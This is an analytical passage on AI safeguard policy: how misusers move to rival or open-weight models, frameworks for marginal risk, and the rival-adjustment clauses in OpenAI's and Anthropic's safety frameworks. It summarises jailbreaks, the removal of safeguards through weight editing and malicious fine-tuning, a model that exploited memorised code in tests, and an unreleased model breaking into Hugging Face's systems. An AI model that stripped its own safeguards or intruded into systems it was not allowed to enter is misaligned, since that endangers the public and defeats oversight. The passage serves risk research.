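For deliberate misuse, there is now some evidence on each of the three conditions in Williams and colleagues' brief: that attackers know about the risky rival model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

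Information about models' dangerous abilities may not be public, so an attacker may not know which model is best suited to the job and may use a famous one instead. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) provide some support for this in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They used a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and read a sample of the discussions closely. Most of the AI products that people had adopted were mainstream ones rather than tools made for crime. But people on these forums also compare how strict different models are, so ignorance of the alternatives is more likely to stop an attacker who works alone than one who can ask a forum for advice.

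Hughes and colleagues found that by late 2024 forum users were frustrated because jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots had become harder to find and soon stopped working. Discussion moved towards open-weight models, which people can run themselves and which never receive a developer's fixes. But users found these models slower, generally much worse and demanding to run, so there was some displacement, but to a weaker substitute. If 80% of blocked people switch to a model that is half as useful to them, the safeguard in the earlier example averts 10.8 harms, more than when 60% switch to an equally good model.

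This evidence is limited because forum users may be wrong about which models are useful, and successful criminals have reasons not to post. The study also leaves out states and serious organised crime, which can more easily afford to run a large model. Open-weight models keep improving, too, so complaints about their quality may not stay true. Another finding is that beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. This weakens the case for safeguards, because a beginner's substitute is often an old script rather than another AI model, and blocking the AI may change very little.

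Switching can also take almost no effort. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and filtered sexual content out of the training data for version 2 later that year. On Civitai, a site where people share modified models, Kamachee and colleagues counted 186 variants of version 2 tagged as sexual, compared with 37,075 for version 1. These counts include sexual material of all kinds, not only abusive images. The difference suggests that the filter was very effective on version 2 itself, so b was probably high, although the versions differed in other ways as well. The counts don't measure s, but it may have been close to 1, since version 1 was still free to download and users wrote that people had abandoned version 2 because it could not make such images.

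Kamachee and colleagues still reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, partly because many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare the problem to online piracy. Determined people can always find a pirated film, but Kamachee and colleagues cite research showing that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The effect is modest and comes from a different market, but it is hard to explain if everyone simply searches a little harder for pirated copies.

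Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can do more harm with a combination of models than with any one of them, so a calculation that assumes no gain from combining models may be wrong. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly stopping people who appeared to be using more than one model. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in a Chinese influence operation. OpenAI can see only its own part of this work, so its reports don't show how much the other models added.

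According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to examine directly. The open-weight model would then help them get past a closed model's safeguards, as well as being a substitute for that model.

When two models complement each other, a safeguard on one can reduce harm even if everyone it blocks switches to the other. Suppose models A and B are equally dangerous, with attempts succeeding 2% of the time using either alone and 3% using both. All 1,000 people plan to use both, but A's safeguard blocks 900 of them, who continue with B alone. The safeguard averts 900 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 9 harms.

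### Protection that adds up and protection with a weakest link

So far there has been one safeguard and one rival. With many developers, the value of each one's effort depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual contributions can produce something that everyone shares. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates them with the defence of a city:

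- **Adding up.** The city has one wall, and its strength depends on the total work of all the builders. Every builder's effort helps, even if others are lazy.
- **Weakest link.** The wall's height varies, and attackers climb over the lowest part. Raising any other part is a waste of stone.
- **Best shot.** The city has several walls, and only the highest matters. One good builder is enough.

The equal-risk argument assumes that AI safeguards work like the wall with a low point. In the formula, this is true when s is 1 and the products are equally dangerous, because then only the least protected product matters. If s is 0, each developer's safeguard reduces harm regardless of what the others do, so the benefits add up. Most real cases fall in between, and the same safeguard can work differently against different people.

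| Safeguard | How protection combines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing mistakes, such as bad health advice | Adds up | Users are not seeking the harm, so they have little reason to leave |
| Refusals and classifiers, against casual misuse | Mostly adds up | Some people give up or never find a less strict model |
| Refusals and classifiers, against determined attackers | Close to weakest link | They can search for the least protected model that is good enough |
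| Security for the weights | Weakest link among equally capable models | A thief needs to steal only one of them |
| Delayed release | Weakest link | The capability becomes available when the first developer releases it |
| Keeping a model from escaping control | Roughly adds up if failures are independent | Each uncontrolled model brings its own chance of disaster |
| Sharing warnings and fixes with defenders | Often best shot | One developer's published fix can protect everyone |

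Google DeepMind treats the security of model weights similarly. Its safety framework, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, describes its recommended security levels as effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them. That is reasonable when several developers hold equivalent models, but it does not apply to a developer whose model has a dangerous capability that no other model has, because a thief would have no other target.

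Varian's analysis suggests that the number of developers matters too. When developers' costs differ, adding more of them increases safety if protection depends on their combined effort, but reduces it if protection depends on whoever does the least. This is because each new developer might find the work too expensive and do little. Weakest-link safeguards should therefore become less protective as more companies learn to build dangerous models, even if most of those companies are careful.

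Even when harm depends on the least protected model, one developer's safeguard may be necessary to reduce it, though not enough alone. Suppose attackers would cause 20 harms using any of three equally dangerous models, and they always find one without a safeguard. If two developers adopt safeguards, all 20 harms still happen. If the third also adopts one, and each safeguard blocks the same 90% of people, the three together prevent 18 of the 20 harms. It would be strange to give the third developer all the credit, since its safeguard would have been useless without the other two.

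Hirshleifer found that people acting separately tend to provide too little of a shared good, but that the problem is much milder under the weakest-link rule than when efforts add up. Nobody can free ride under the weakest-link rule, because a builder who neglects part of the wall lowers the protection for everyone, including himself. When efforts add up, he can rely on his neighbours' work. This is only mildly encouraging for AI, because the least careful developer may not believe in the danger. The others then have little reason to do more than it does, and standards can gradually fall as a result.

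### The best case for the equal-risk argument

The argument is strongest when a safeguard has serious downsides and nearly everyone it blocks moves to an equally good substitute. If displacement in the original example is 98%, the safeguard averts only 0.36 of the 20 harms. Suppose network defenders also use the model to prevent 10 attacks a year, each as damaging as one of those harms, and the safeguard mistakenly blocks enough of their work to reduce this to 9. The safeguard then does more harm than good, and its developer would be right to remove it or make it more precise.

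Commey describes a version of this case in which a hostile state has already built or stolen an adequate substitute, or downloaded a foreign one. Withholding a new model leaves that state's abilities unchanged but may deprive defenders of a useful tool. In his model, releasing the weights with safeguards is then better if the gains to defenders and other users outweigh the extra harm from opportunists and the disadvantage of not being able to take the weights back.

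Delaying a model's public release can also be nearly useless. Some developers give selected defenders early access so that they can prepare before everyone else gets the model. In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, while attackers need three months to find a substitute. With a year of early access, the defenders have only about an 11% chance of finishing first. More time would hardly help, because the attackers don't wait for the public release to look for a substitute.

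The same calculation gives the opposite answer if defenders can find substitutes more easily than attackers. Suppose attackers would need five years on average to get an equivalent model and defenders only eight months. A year later, releasing the model would have added 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders, assuming both can use it equally well.

Anyone with enough skill can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but Commey shows that they are still worth having if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause legitimate users. For illustration, he assumes that they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful for defence. A developer could try to measure both effects.

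Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of settings to see which assumptions matter most. The most restrictive policy, keeping the weights private and controlling who could use the model, came out best in 25% of the combinations where sophisticated attackers were slowest to find substitutes and in 13% of those where they were fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse made a bigger difference. The same policy was best in 2.5% of the combinations where such misuse was lowest and in 38% of those where it was highest. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. But they suggest that anyone arguing that restricting a model is pointless should consider casual users at least as carefully as a state that already has a substitute.

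## How would one show that rival or open-weight AI models are equally risky?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at attacking software that the company did not make it generally available. Two months later, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody could now keep such abilities from malicious people. He reasoned that models anyone can download had caught up with the best closed ones.

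Someone who says that two AI models are equally risky could mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- They are equally capable in tests. Showing this takes results on the same difficult tasks, with the same tools and computing budget, and with each model's safeguards off.
- They are equally capable once safeguards count. Testers have to try to get dangerous help from each model in the form the public can obtain, and record how long that takes and how likely the developer is to notice.
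- They cause equal harm in use. This depends on how many people misuse each model, what they achieve with it, and what they would have achieved without it.

The ranking can change from one measure to the next. Suppose that with safeguards off, closed model A succeeds in 60% of attempted attacks and open-weight model B in 30%. A's filter stops 95% of attempts, while B's users have removed its safeguards. A thousand attackers try A once each because it is well known and easy to access, and 50 make the effort to run B.

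| | Closed model A | Open-weight model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with safeguards off | 60% | 30% |
| Success in the form attackers can get | 3% | 30% |
| Attackers who try it | 1,000 | 50 |
| Successful attacks | 30 | 15 |

Model A is twice as capable as model B and contributes to twice as many attacks, even though B is ten times as likely to help someone who tries it. Model A's 3% figure would rise if its users kept trying until they found a jailbreak.

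### A framework for comparing risks

Much of the work on this question starts from a method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out. They thought that people disagreed so much about open-weight models partly because each study analysed a different part of the problem. Their framework for measuring marginal risk has six steps, which they applied to sexual images of real people made without consent:

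1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here, individuals and online groups alter photographs of public figures or people they know.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit group helps them coordinate.
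4. Look for evidence of added risk. Someone can adapt an open-weight model to produce images of a particular person, and people with no special skill can then use the adapted version.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. The models run on ordinary laptops and even phones, so recalling them is impractical, but websites can stop distributing versions made for abuse.
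6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, people will go on misusing models that are already out, even if future ones have better safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added considerable risk in this case. But they judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use them too, and no malicious user was known to have succeeded with an open-weight model.

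That second conclusion relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions look weaker in 2026, now that attackers can download models that write working attacks. The 2024 judgement may have been right at the time, but it is a poor reason to be relaxed about a model released now.

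Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. They concluded that these studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that they were wrong. The same standard applies to a developer that wants to show its model adds no risk. A table of similar test scores covers part of step four and leaves out how well anyone can defend against either model. Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that closed models are safe, because their filters can fail.

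They acknowledged that the framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It is therefore an incomplete method for deciding whether to release a model.

Marginal risk has since become a common idea in developers' risk assessments, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. He proposes that developers specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they test anything. This would help with claims of equal risk, because two models may be equally useful to a government with a data centre but differ greatly in how much they help a teenager with a laptop. Tse and colleagues compare a new open-weight model with the best closed models to decide how closely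 to examine it. One that exceeds them gets the most testing and an outside audit, while one well below them gets a lighter check.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used this kind of comparison before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little if users can retrain the model to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers therefore took the role of an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

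They called their method malicious fine-tuning. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist material, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

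OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models and with o3, one of its own closed models. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model did worse than o3 on all but one, where it was a point ahead. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, though on most tests another one already came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3–5 points more than DeepSeek R1. The cybersecurity training made little difference. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

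The comparison with o3 also gave evidence about absolute risk. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level it calls "High", at which a model would give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, so a model that scored below o3 was probably below that level too. The comparison with open-weight models measured marginal risk instead. The researchers concluded that the release would add little risk, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

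They listed several weaknesses in the study. They had not retrained the rival open-weight models or given them the same tools, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they used small training sets and simple tools. On some tests the margin of error was several points. They also compared models only by test scores, although a model that is easier to run or modify could be more dangerous at the same score.

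The researchers also warned developers to watch absolute risk, because a series of open-weight releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, could eventually reach the High level or the more serious Critical one. By April 2026 the best closed models were far better at cybersecurity than o3 had been, so a new open-weight model could now be no more dangerous than its rivals but much more dangerous than gpt-oss.

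### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, by finding how long ago the best closed models reached an open-weight model's current level. They include the research group Epoch AI, which collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*; the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026).

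| Estimate | Open-weight model | Abilities compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | Overall | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
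| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

Uren's claim was therefore premature as a statement about capability. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in June, but CAISI found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Part of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short tasks testing particular skills, but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI considers the simulated attack result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model might also stall because it is bad at long projects in general, rather than at hacking.

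The gap between open-weight and closed models will probably look shorter if the comparison leaves out closed models available only to selected customers, as Mythos Preview was. The date from which the gap is counted can also change its length. If an open-weight model released in August matches a closed model from February, it is six months behind on the day of its release, but someone counting back from October will call it eight months behind.

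A gap in months is also a poor measure of danger, because progress is uneven. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared in April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity that UK AISI had ever seen. An open-weight model four months behind in May lacked those jumps, so it may have trailed in capability by much more than one four months behind in March.

### What similar scores can hide

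By August Z.AI had a better model, GLM-5.3. Anthropic's researchers tested how well it could write *exploits*, which are working attacks that use a flaw in software. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On this test, at least, an open-weight model nearly matched a closed model that was four months older.

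These numbers are good evidence that the two models are in the same range, but they don't establish that the models are equal. If the attempts were independent, Mythos Preview's true success rate could be anywhere from about three percentage points below GLM-5.3's to six points above it. A tester who wants to show equality should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then run enough attempts to rule out a difference of that size.

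Two models can also get similar scores because a test is too easy. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on several of the tests first used to compare them, and that only harder tests showed how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits.

Partial credit causes a similar problem. In July the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on the same Chrome flaws. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores it at 32%, because it often completed the early stages of an exploit. But in 41 tries it never reached the last and most serious stage, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest closed models reached in about 20 of 41. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed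 it in six or seven. One success proves that a model can do something, but an attacker who fails nine times on a real network is much more likely to set off an alarm.

Some models pass tests from memory. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in publicly available code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this won't help it find a flaw that was always there. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so how memory affects a comparison between models depends on which one remembers more.

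### What a delay of a few months is worth

If an open-weight model will be equally capable in four months, restricting a closed model now can still prevent harm during those months. It can also prevent harm afterwards if defenders use the time to repair software.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a widely used program, and the program's makers can use it to fix 250 a month. If attackers get an equally good model on the same day, they can search for all 1,000. If they get it two months later, 500 are left, and after four months there are none. By delaying attackers' access, the model's developer makes the capability much less useful for attacking that program, even if attackers eventually get it.

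Something like this happened with the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that its maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. At the old rate of 30 a month, Mozilla would have fixed about 120 in the four months before GLM-5.3 appeared. Access to the model wasn't the only cause of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that its engineers had also become much better at directing such models and filtering their results. Attackers might never have found or used many of the bugs, so fixing them did not necessarily prevent attacks.

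A fix protects people only after it reaches their computers. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can sometimes read a fix before users receive it and work out what the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An exploit needed only one click from the victim. A delay is therefore useful for less time than the gap between two models, and for the least time on devices whose owners rarely update them.

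Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. According to Baptista and Chen, a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Even this short delay would be enough to fix about 200 bugs at Mozilla's April pace. Smaller software projects, with few staff and no early access, would probably benefit much less.

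### Safeguards, cost and skill

The tests of Kimi K3 compared only capability. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards on. That makes a large difference to someone choosing a model to misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

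Open-weight developers can add safeguards. Z.AI, for example, trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals by editing the weights, and the model could still do most of its normal work. According to UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, someone can undo current tamper-resistance training in a few minutes with a few dozen training examples. UK AISI still considers filters on open-weight models useful against accidents and unsophisticated users.

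Attackers can often download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have removed the safeguards from thousands of open-weight text models.

Developers of closed models can still monitor users and close accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before using the models best at writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from the program's maker, so developers will miss some misuse and block some honest work.

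Open-weight models are often cheaper. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Low prices matter most to attackers who can tolerate many failed attempts. But these prices are for using a model on someone else's computers, where the operator might notice misuse. Attackers who want complete privacy have to run the model themselves, and the largest models require expensive equipment and the skill to use it.

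That barrier falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. The blogger jyn argues that anyone with some savings can already run GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, day and night. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a newly disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. It combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

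### Which models do malicious users choose?

There is much less evidence about actual misuse than about capability. Most of the detailed cases involve closed models, because their developers publish reports on the people they catch. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed a large espionage campaign in which, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the attackers used Claude to automate 80–90% of the work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes a later report on people who had misused AI models for surveillance and to develop conventional weapons. OpenAI's reports from 2025 and 2026 describe influence operations that used ChatGPT, some alongside other companies' models.

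There are signs that attackers use open-weight models too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak, though such talk is weaker evidence than an attack. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. However, an agent is a program that lets a model carry out a series of actions, and an open-source agent can often run on a closed model, so this alone does not establish which kind of model the attackers used.

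The evidence is clearest for abusive images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Investigators can find these images in circulation, and the people who make them share modified models and advice. By contrast, a hacker who used an AI model to write an exploit may leave only the exploit, with nothing to indicate which model wrote it.

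This difference in visibility biases the published record. Suppose 100 criminals use a closed model and another 100 run an open-weight one on their own computers. The closed model's developer detects 30 of the first group, but investigators identify the model used by only 3 of the second, perhaps after seizing a server. The record contains ten times as many cases for the closed model, although equal numbers of criminals used each.

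Closed models are hard to compare with one another for a similar reason. A developer that searches carefully for criminal customers and publishes what it finds will seem to have more of them than one that does neither. Similarly, Tesla's automatic crash reports could make its cars look worse than those of rivals that learned of fewer crashes.

Investigators could produce better evidence by starting with a sample of attacks, rather than with one developer's customers, and trying to identify the model behind each. They would also have to report the cases they couldn't solve, because those are the most likely to involve a model on a private computer. Until someone does this, a shortage of known attacks with open-weight models is weak evidence that they are safe. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes the same point about the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse. But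 the gaps in the record don't show that open-weight models cause as much harm as closed ones, and a developer who wants to use that claim against a safeguard still needs evidence for it.

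## Which AI safety policies and laws adjust safeguards to what rivals release?

Several AI developers have decided in advance how rivals' models may affect their own safeguards, and have set this out in *safety frameworks*, published policies on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, a research organisation, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had found thirteen organisations with one, at least six of which referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

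The clauses differ in what the developer compares its model with, what must happen before the comparison counts, and how sure the developer must be about the rival. Some let a developer weaken its safeguards, while others require it to strengthen them.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the most detailed permission to lower safeguards, and it uses two baselines. To decide whether a model is dangerous, OpenAI mostly compares it with a world before modern AI. For the "High" level in biology, for example, it compares the help a model gives a novice with the help the novice would get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, rivals' later releases cannot change the result. The more serious "Critical" level covers models that could, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new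 threat.

Rivals matter when OpenAI decides how much protection a dangerous model needs. If another leading developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" the facts, and it must then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
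- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause mentions Critical capability, so this is a fair account of what it might allow, though the conditions make it much narrower. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The clause fits awkwardly with that promise, because OpenAI could hardly lower safeguards it had not yet specified.

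OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's still allows it to weaken them considerably. Suppose five equally popular models filter dangerous requests. Four filters block 95% of the requests and the fifth blocks 80%, so 8% get through on average. If the first four developers all cut their filters to 81%, each still does better than the fifth, but 19.2% of requests now get through. Harm would rise considerably unless the people stopped by the stricter filters were already succeeding elsewhere. When the rival is an open-weight model with no working safeguards, almost any filter satisfies the promise. Protection therefore depends mainly on the condition that overall risk not increase in a "meaningful" way, and OpenAI does not define "meaningful".

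Rivals can also affect a decision without a formal adjustment. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, among other factors. As written, the three conditions do not apply to that judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence a release without any public acknowledgement.

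In its most serious case so far, OpenAI added restrictions rather than relaxing them. In August 2026 it announced that its coming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks and indefinitely delayed its largest planned training run of that kind. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and did not mention rivals' safeguards as a reason to do less. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

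The 2025 clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still applying the old framework to Astra in September, but at the end of that month it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its new practices.

Even if the clause survives, OpenAI must now also satisfy a second policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats, but its section on accepting risk has no adjustment for careless rivals. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or withhold the model. The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one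 incident. A developer may therefore still be legally bound to keep a safeguard that its voluntary policy would allow it to lower.

### How Anthropic's exception became its starting point

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The main exception was an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

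Anthropic broadened the exception a year later, in October 2024. It might now lower its safeguards if another leading developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rival's model did not need to exist yet. Anthropic might lower its safeguards in this case because the extra risk would be small. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and to press the US government to act.

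In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if its rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. Version 3 did not lower any safeguard already in place, but it dropped the commitment to pause.

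Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND considers security designed to stop the world's most capable hacking institutions "currently not possible".

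Some commitments still do not depend on what other developers do. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including its classifiers. Under this policy, a rival's lack of a filter would not justify removing Anthropic's. But security strong enough to keep state hackers from stealing the weights, once a commitment for future models, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

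Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model could help create new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would have to recruit if it had only the best AI models of 2023. As at OpenAI, a newer rival model therefore cannot make a dangerous model look harmless at this stage.

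The company can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead, but it has to do so openly. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In that report it must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals. If Anthropic believes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also cover:

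- how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones
- what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally approve the report. When marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it too. This is a sensible precaution because the executives who make the comparison have a commercial interest in the answer, but it is limited because Anthropic decides whether the role was major. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic mostly reports on itself and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

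### What Anthropic promises to do if rivals are careful

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to do more:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
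- **All its competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay if necessary.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt something similar at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to do at least as well, but it will not necessarily delay.

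The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A model could be very dangerous in biology without coming close to either condition.

Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover the situation behind the equal-risk argument. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, and one rival is careless. Neither promise applies, because one requires Anthropic to be ahead and the other requires all its competitors to be careful. Even with ten competitors, one careless company would be enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match the other nine. If Anthropic keeps the promise to delay when it is ahead by using a six-month lead for safety work, its rivals may catch up, and it then no longer has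 to wait. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause in other circumstances too, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but that is not a commitment.

OpenAI must confirm that a rival is careless before lowering its safeguards, while Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Uncertainty about rivals therefore keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but frees Anthropic from the duty to match. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the burden of proof is at least as important as the list of situations.

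### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

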